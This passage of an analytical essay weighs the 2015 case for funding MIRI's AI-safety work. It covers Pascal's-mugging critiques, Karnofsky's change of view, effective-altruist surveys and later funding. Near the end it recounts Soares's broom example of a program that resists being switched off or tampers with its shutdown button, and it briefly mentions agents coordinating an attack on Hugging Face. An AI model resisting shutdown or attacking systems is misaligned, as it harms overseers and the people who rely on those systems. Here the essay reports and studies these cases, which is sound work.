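A campaign volunteer can estimate the odds from past elections, but a donor to MIRI in 2015 had no comparable record. One reader of Lewis's post argued that this lack of evidence matters more than how small the probability is. Astronomers might have good evidence for a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting an asteroid strike, while a guess about AI could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

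Matthews's early critics tried to show that the chance could not be as small as he feared. Alexander calculated the odds that, within a single second, a tornado lifts an AI researcher into the air, a meteorite strikes him and terrorists blow him up, combined with the odds of two lottery wins and a tied presidential election between Trump and Sanders. The result was 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times the 10⁻⁶⁶ that Matthews had offered as a possible effect of a donation.

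The example is a good warning against inventing very small numbers. It supports Bensinger's case much less, because it doesn't rebut Matthews's other figure, a 10⁻¹⁷ chance that a donation succeeds. If only the people alive today counted, a donation with that chance would save less than a millionth of a life on average. A donor would still need to count the 10⁵² future lives to make it worthwhile.

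Carey started from Matthews's doubts about whether AI was possible and whether intelligence alone would let a computer dominate people. He argued that someone who is merely unsure about such questions should assign probabilities closer to 50% than to 10⁻¹⁵. He added that the median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI at some point between 2035 and 2050. This is a fair reply about the baseline risk, but not about the marginal difference a donation makes. Being unsure whether a $1,000 gift will prevent a catastrophe is no reason to put the chance anywhere near 50%.

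Both critics thought Matthews had attacked an argument that AI-risk researchers did not need. Alexander wrote that they seldom used it, though Carey conceded it was a bit awkward that people were still citing it. Some still do, including the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who defends it in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* by reasoning that if 10⁵² future people have even a 0.01% chance of existing, lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰ creates 10²⁸ expected lives. Matthews reported a real argument but was wrong to treat it as the only serious case for funding MIRI.

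The philosopher David Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, criticizes reasoning like that of Bentham's Bulldog. He says that when a bold claim about the future is attacked, its advocate assigns it a "nontrivial" probability, such as 1%, instead of producing new evidence, and argues that the stakes are enormous enough for that probability to suffice. Thorstad objects that 1% is a high probability to assign without an argument. People can invent endless incompatible stories about the future, and most of them must be extremely improbable because they cannot all be true. For example, he would readily assign a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols.

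His main example is the "time of perils" hypothesis. On the versions that support the largest estimates, existential risk is perhaps 10–20% this century, will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and will then stay low for a million years or more. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high baseline risk can make it less valuable to reduce the risk, so people who appeal to the far future need something like this hypothesis. If humanity survives this century, it can expect only about four more at a constant risk of 20% per century, but about a thousand at 0.1%. Preventing a catastrophe now therefore gains far less if the world will remain dangerous afterwards.

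Bensinger is less vulnerable to this objection than the writers Thorstad quotes, because he does not appeal to the size of the far future. He also cannot rest his case on a 1% chance, because he has said that MIRI would change direction if the risks were very unlikely. But Thorstad wants a direct argument for any claim that the probability is substantial, and Bensinger offers only a brief one.

Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticizes, replied that he had used 1% only to illustrate how expected value works. He also argued that calling a hypothesis "inconclusive" does not show that anyone can ignore it. He is right about that, but someone still has to work out what probability the evidence supports.

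Thorstad quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, who suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. Wiblin's imaginary team of five has a chance 30 times higher. Forty years of the team's work would cost about $50 million at MIRI's 2015 costs of very roughly $250,000 per researcher per year.

If only the eight billion people now alive count, and a catastrophe would kill them all, Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound implies a cost of about $12,500 per expected life saved, and Wiblin's example implies about $20. According to figures that Alexander quotes from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, $15,000 given to an effective health charity buys about 300 years of healthy life, so $12,500 would buy about 250. Giving to the health charity therefore does much more good per dollar than AI safety work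 at the lower bound, but much less than the work in Wiblin's example. A donor could favor AI safety without counting future people, but only by trusting an estimate much closer to Wiblin's than to the lower bound.

### Could the work do harm?

A campaign volunteer at least knows which candidate the work is meant to help, but alignment researchers may unintentionally help people build dangerous AI. The researchers' marginal difference is therefore the chance that they prevent a catastrophe minus the chance that they cause one. If Wiblin's team had a 0.03% chance of preventing one and a 0.02% chance of causing one, the risk would cancel two-thirds of the expected benefit. If the chance of causing one were above 0.03%, funding the team would do more harm than good in expectation. Thornley agreed with a reader who said that people entering the field should take both chances into account.

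This worry was behind Wei Dai's question to Soares about harm in the June 2015 Q&A. Soares answered, in part, that he could see few paths to a good outcome. Developers might build an aligned AI powerful enough to prevent misaligned systems from rapidly improving themselves. Otherwise, people would need to coordinate globally on a very large scale, either to proceed slowly or to go straight to emulating human brains. Both looked hard, but he thought aligned AI was slightly more promising and that research like MIRI's was necessary to keep it possible.

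Soares thought that, on balance, MIRI's research "creates some wins and moves some losses sooner", which he called a fair trade. He also followed a rule of thumb that someone who sees a big fire should try to put it out without worrying too much about starting others. This rule does not answer Dai, who asked whether MIRI might be making the existing danger worse.

Soares's answer is also in tension with Bensinger's forecast. Bensinger thinks disaster may become much less likely if the wider field takes up alignment, which would take time. Soares was willing to give up ten years in exchange for better theoretical foundations. If MIRI's work brought advanced AI forward by that much, other researchers would lose a decade in which they might have changed course, and some outcomes that went badly might have gone well with the extra time.

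## Effective altruism's turn toward AI risk, and MIRI's change of course

Bensinger wrote the essay for a movement that had already begun to take AI risk more seriously. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, had publicly declined to recommend MIRI. By the time the essay appeared, he thought AI alignment was a real problem, and his organization had started to fund work on it.

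### Karnofsky's case against MIRI

GiveWell's readers had repeatedly asked it to evaluate MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky (2012) replied that the institute's argument for its work "seems both wrong and poorly argued", and that withholding money would probably serve its mission better than donating. He thought existential risk was a fairly promising area for philanthropy, but objected to the institute and its plan.

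The institute planned to develop a theory for giving the first superhuman AI goals compatible with what people want. Karnofsky imagined that the institute had such a theory, believed it was airtight, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check it. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if someone switched the machine on. The theory might describe human values wrongly, or the machine might have a flawed model of the world, and by the institute's own reasoning even a small error could be fatal. He argued that complex plans usually fail when people cannot test them and correct mistakes along the way.

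Karnofsky thought a "tool" AI would be safer than an agent. An agent works out which action would best achieve a goal and carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but only displays the result. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, which the user can ignore. He expected advanced AI to work like this because almost all software did, and he complained that the institute had hardly discussed the possibility.

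### Why he changed his mind

In September 2016, Karnofsky described his change of view in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that any topic this important would have its own experts, and that if computer scientists ignored MIRI, they probably had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to publish.

He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting people who worked in AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks, or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. Then Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it before its release, found its message very similar to MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead the book got a lot of favorable attention, Stuart Russell agreed that there was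 an alignment problem, and the published criticisms seemed weak to Karnofsky. Reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that the strong counterarguments did not exist.

This reasoning removes an objection to MIRI's case, but it is not evidence that a catastrophe is likely. Karnofsky also had technical reasons. Rapid progress in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, led him to think that agents might be easier to build than tools. Deep learning also made it very hard to see how a system reached its conclusions, which weakened his earlier hope that people could inspect a tool's reasoning.

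He had accepted that the risk was real months before Bensinger's essay appeared, and he does not mention the essay when he explains why. The essay therefore cannot have caused the change of mind that mattered most for the movement's funding, and there is no direct evidence that it influenced later decisions.

MIRI did influence Karnofsky in other ways. He had once thought that Pascal's mugging was his main disagreement with most of MIRI's supporters, who told him that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best charity. A conversation with MIRI, which it published in January 2014, helped convince him that its staff did not argue this way. They generally expected to give positive reasons for assigning the key scenarios a relatively high probability, although he noted that this sometimes meant only "at least 1%". Karnofsky had therefore heard Bensinger's central message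 well before Bensinger wrote the essay.

### Open Philanthropy's review

GiveWell published Open Philanthropy's review of AI risk in August 2015, shortly before the essay. The reviewers took the danger seriously but were much less sure of it than Soares or Bensinger. They did not know when human-level AI would arrive, whether narrower systems would transform the world first, or whether advanced AI would pursue goals at all. They were also unsure how quickly AI would overtake people. Chess programs, for example, took decades to go from playing at the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

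The reviewers concluded that extreme uncertainty, combined with a plausible danger and very large stakes, favored preparing. Bensinger told effective altruists not to give to AI safety "just in case", but the reviewers recommended something close to that. Their position is not a Pascal's mugging, because they considered the danger plausible, and it is easier to defend than Bensinger's because it does not require catastrophe to be probable.

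One of the reviewers' arguments is weak. Many prominent researchers had signed an open letter calling for work to keep AI beneficial, but the reviewers did not know how many of them worried about losing control of it. The reviewers reasoned that if the signers were worried, the danger should be taken more seriously, and that if they were not, qualified people were failing to examine the question, which was also cause for concern. The second possibility supports the claim that the problem is neglected, but does little to show that it is real.

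The review also covered the danger that governments or other groups might use advanced AI for war or social control, a danger MIRI had mostly left aside. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a founder of Anthropic, suggested that this might be one of the most understudied risks.

Karnofsky was still unsure whether the field needed his money, since Elon Musk's gift and the new attention from researchers might have meant it was no longer neglected. Over the following months, Open Philanthropy commissioned Daniel Dewey, who had sat on the California panel with Soares, to survey the field. During that time Karnofsky also came to expect transformative AI sooner. In 2016 he called the cause an outstanding philanthropic opportunity. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that his change from skeptic to advocate was "a major factor" in his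 organization's decision to work on AI.

### A dispute over what the movement was for

Besides his concerns about the arithmetic, Dylan Matthews worried that effective altruism, which began by fighting poverty, was becoming a movement in which computer scientists had persuaded each other that computer science research was the best way to save the world.

Karnofsky's account partly answers this suspicion, because most of the AI researchers he heard about had reached no such conclusion. But a close-knit group can talk itself into a belief, and the people who decided what to fund had ties to that group. Karnofsky shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had come to Open Philanthropy from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Karnofsky acknowledged that his changing social circle had influenced him, though he called it a relatively minor factor.

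Other effective altruists replied to Matthews that the movement was a "big tent", that people focused on AI were a minority within it, and that nobody should dismiss global poverty as a rounding error. They also argued that effective altruists had always tried to work out which problems mattered most, so they should be willing to accept unexpected answers if the evidence supported them.

Kaufman defended pluralism although he believed the AI-risk advocates were wrong. He traced the disagreement to questions on which thoughtful people differ, such as whether it is good to bring more people into existence and whether anyone can make progress without good feedback. He also argued that donations to AI safety mostly did not come at the expense of the poor, because without effective altruism most of those donors would have spent the money on themselves. A few donors switched from Oxfam to MIRI,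 but many more people joined the movement and gave far more to poverty charities than before.

This is a good answer for individual donors in 2015, but it is less convincing for a large foundation, which would have given its money away anyway and has to divide it between causes.

### What effective altruists preferred

Surveys of the movement show a gradual shift. Gaensbauer (2015), in *What Cause(s) Do You Support?*, reported that 579 respondents to the 2014 survey favored work on poverty and 332 favored work on AI risks. The next survey opened in November 2015, three months after Bensinger's essay. Cundy (2016), in *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, found that poverty was the top priority of 37% of respondents, more than any other cause. Respondents had most often discovered the movement through Less Wrong, a website that Yudkowsky founded and where people often discussed AI risk.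 If this skewed the sample, it probably raised AI's share rather than poverty's.

Peter Hurford, whose doubts about unproven causes Soares had answered in 2015, helped analyze the 2017 survey. He and Barnett found that effective altruists had become more favorable toward AI as a cause and less likely to rate poverty as a top or near-top cause. Newcomers in 2017 favored poverty work more than longer-standing members did, which suggests that some people changed their priorities after joining.

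The 2019 survey supports this. Rethink Charity found that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of these, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% toward the long-term future and catastrophic risks. About a quarter of all respondents had therefore stopped treating global poverty as their main cause. In a later survey, Moss and Schmiess found that highly involved members tended to give more priority to long-term causes. Involvement may persuade people to favor these causes, but people who disagree with the movement's direction may also drift away, and the surveys cannot separate the two effects.

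Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarizes the 2024 survey results. Global health and poverty dominated the early surveys, but opinions have since become more varied. Support for AI risk and animal welfare has risen steadily since the survey first asked about them, and they are the only two causes to have gained support since 2022.

### Where the money went

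Spending changed later than opinion did, but by much more. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, as Open Philanthropy later recorded, and the Future of Humanity Institute had an annual budget of about $1 million. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), now commits hundreds of times as much to AI safety.

According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. Technical research accounted for $157 million of the 2025 total, up from $46 million a year earlier, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

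| Area | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and growth of the field | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |
| Global health and farm animals | Over $400 million | $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations alone |

The last row comes from two other announcements. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports the 2025 grants. Coefficient Giving has also raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, which it calls a one-off surge.

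These figures do not support the fear that AI would push global poverty aside. AI received about a third of the funder's giving in 2025, and the funder's growing budget has so far allowed it to expand both causes quickly. Foundations still face a trade-off, since the $1 billion for AI could have gone to health instead. Matthews joined the organization in 2025 to work on its fund for abundance and economic growth.

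The funder is moving faster because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, says he at first doubted that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, but changed his mind as progress kept exceeding his expectations. The careers organization 80,000 Hours made a similar choice in 2025, deciding to focus on helping people make the arrival of advanced AI go well.

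The new grants also show how far the field has moved beyond MIRI. The largest, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two years. Its chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, a danger that would not arise from the passive tools Karnofsky expected in 2012.

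Some of MIRI's old ideas and people are still visible in the funder's work. Twelve days after first discussing the institute with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the funder gave an initial $10 million to help him set it up and encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. MIRI had hoped to recruit such mathematicians in 2015. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI before Soares, is now one of the funder's senior AI grantmakers.

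### Reservations about MIRI's research

Open Philanthropy agreed that the problem MIRI worked on was important long before it accepted MIRI's approach, if it ever did. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. This was less than half a percent of the more than $100 million that Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended that year, not counting gifts to GiveWell's top charities.

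Open Philanthropy made the grant despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. It had asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers, including Amodei, and eight outside academics reviewed work from this set. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. One paper impressed its reviewer much more than the others did.

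The reviewers also doubted the work's relevance, and strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if developers built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning. AI has since developed along that path, which makes this the assessment's most damaging criticism of the research MIRI was doing when Bensinger wrote. However, the assessment's methods had limits. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed without longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress, and Open Philanthropy admitted that few people were clearly qualified to judge.

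Open Philanthropy therefore turned down a larger grant of $1.5 million a year but still gave MIRI some support. MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth when almost nobody else did, and it brought new researchers and an unusual point of view into a small field. This reasoning resembles Soares's argument for funding more teams. Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem.

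Open Philanthropy (2017) then increased its support to $3.75 million over three years, or about half of MIRI's budget. An outstanding machine learning researcher had given a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The funder remained skeptical overall, but thought there was a "nontrivial chance" that MIRI's research would prove extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a further $2,652,500 over two years.

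### Soares's case in 2017

Soares made the case to effective altruists again in 2017, when he shared a talk he had given at Google. He began, as Bensinger had, by claiming that science and technology have been the largest influences on welfare. In the transcript, which MIRI also published on its blog, he used the example of Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron.

Soares imagines the broom as a program that chooses actions with a high expected score, where a full cauldron scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The program can always make success slightly more likely, even though the task looks limited. If it calculates a 99.9% chance that the cauldron is full, it fetches more water in case there is a leak. It also resists being switched off, because that could leave the cauldron empty, for a score of 0.

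An obvious remedy is to add a button that changes the goal from filling the cauldron to stopping. But the program then has an incentive to press the button itself or to prevent anyone from pressing it, depending on which goal is easier to achieve. Researchers can remove that incentive by adjusting the scores so that the program expects the same score whether or not the button is pressed. The program then behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, so it has no incentive to keep the button working and will approve an update that deletes it. As of 2017, nobody had found a design that avoided all of these problems.

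The talk also improves on his 2015 argument that computers do exactly what people program them to do. Natural selection optimized humans only for passing on their genes, yet people came to value love, beauty and good food for their own sake, and they use birth control. Soares expected that AI trained by developers who don't understand its inner workings would similarly learn goals that match the intended ones during training but differ in new situations. This argument describes modern AI much better than his example of a cancer-curing machine, although the comparison with evolution cannot show how much the learned goals will differ from the intended ones.

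Soares was still hopeful about research. He said the field had "a lot of low-hanging fruit" and that researchers needed to do a fair amount of the work early. He also thought people should worry less about who would build advanced AI until somebody knew how to build it safely.

### From research to a call to stop

In 2015, Soares left politics to others. MIRI later lost confidence that research would succeed in time, and by 2024 its priorities were policy and public argument, with technical research in a smaller role.

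In September 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods and understanding will kill everyone, and they want governments to agree to stop its development. MIRI now says its efforts failed to prevent an emergency.

This is much bleaker than Bensinger's view that the field could avoid disaster by taking alignment seriously. MIRI has become more pessimistic even though much of what he asked for has happened. Leading companies employ alignment researchers, and one funder alone expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in a year.

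The growth in safety work weakens MIRI's 2015 appeal to donors. It does not by itself refute MIRI, because spending on AI capabilities has also risen sharply and the problem may be harder than Bensinger hoped. If MIRI's current view is right, more money for alignment research will not be enough unless governments also slow or stop AI development. Coefficient Giving is acting on a different view, at least in part. Berger writes that it has no single theory of how to make AI go well, and it spreads its grants across technical research, policy and many possible futures.
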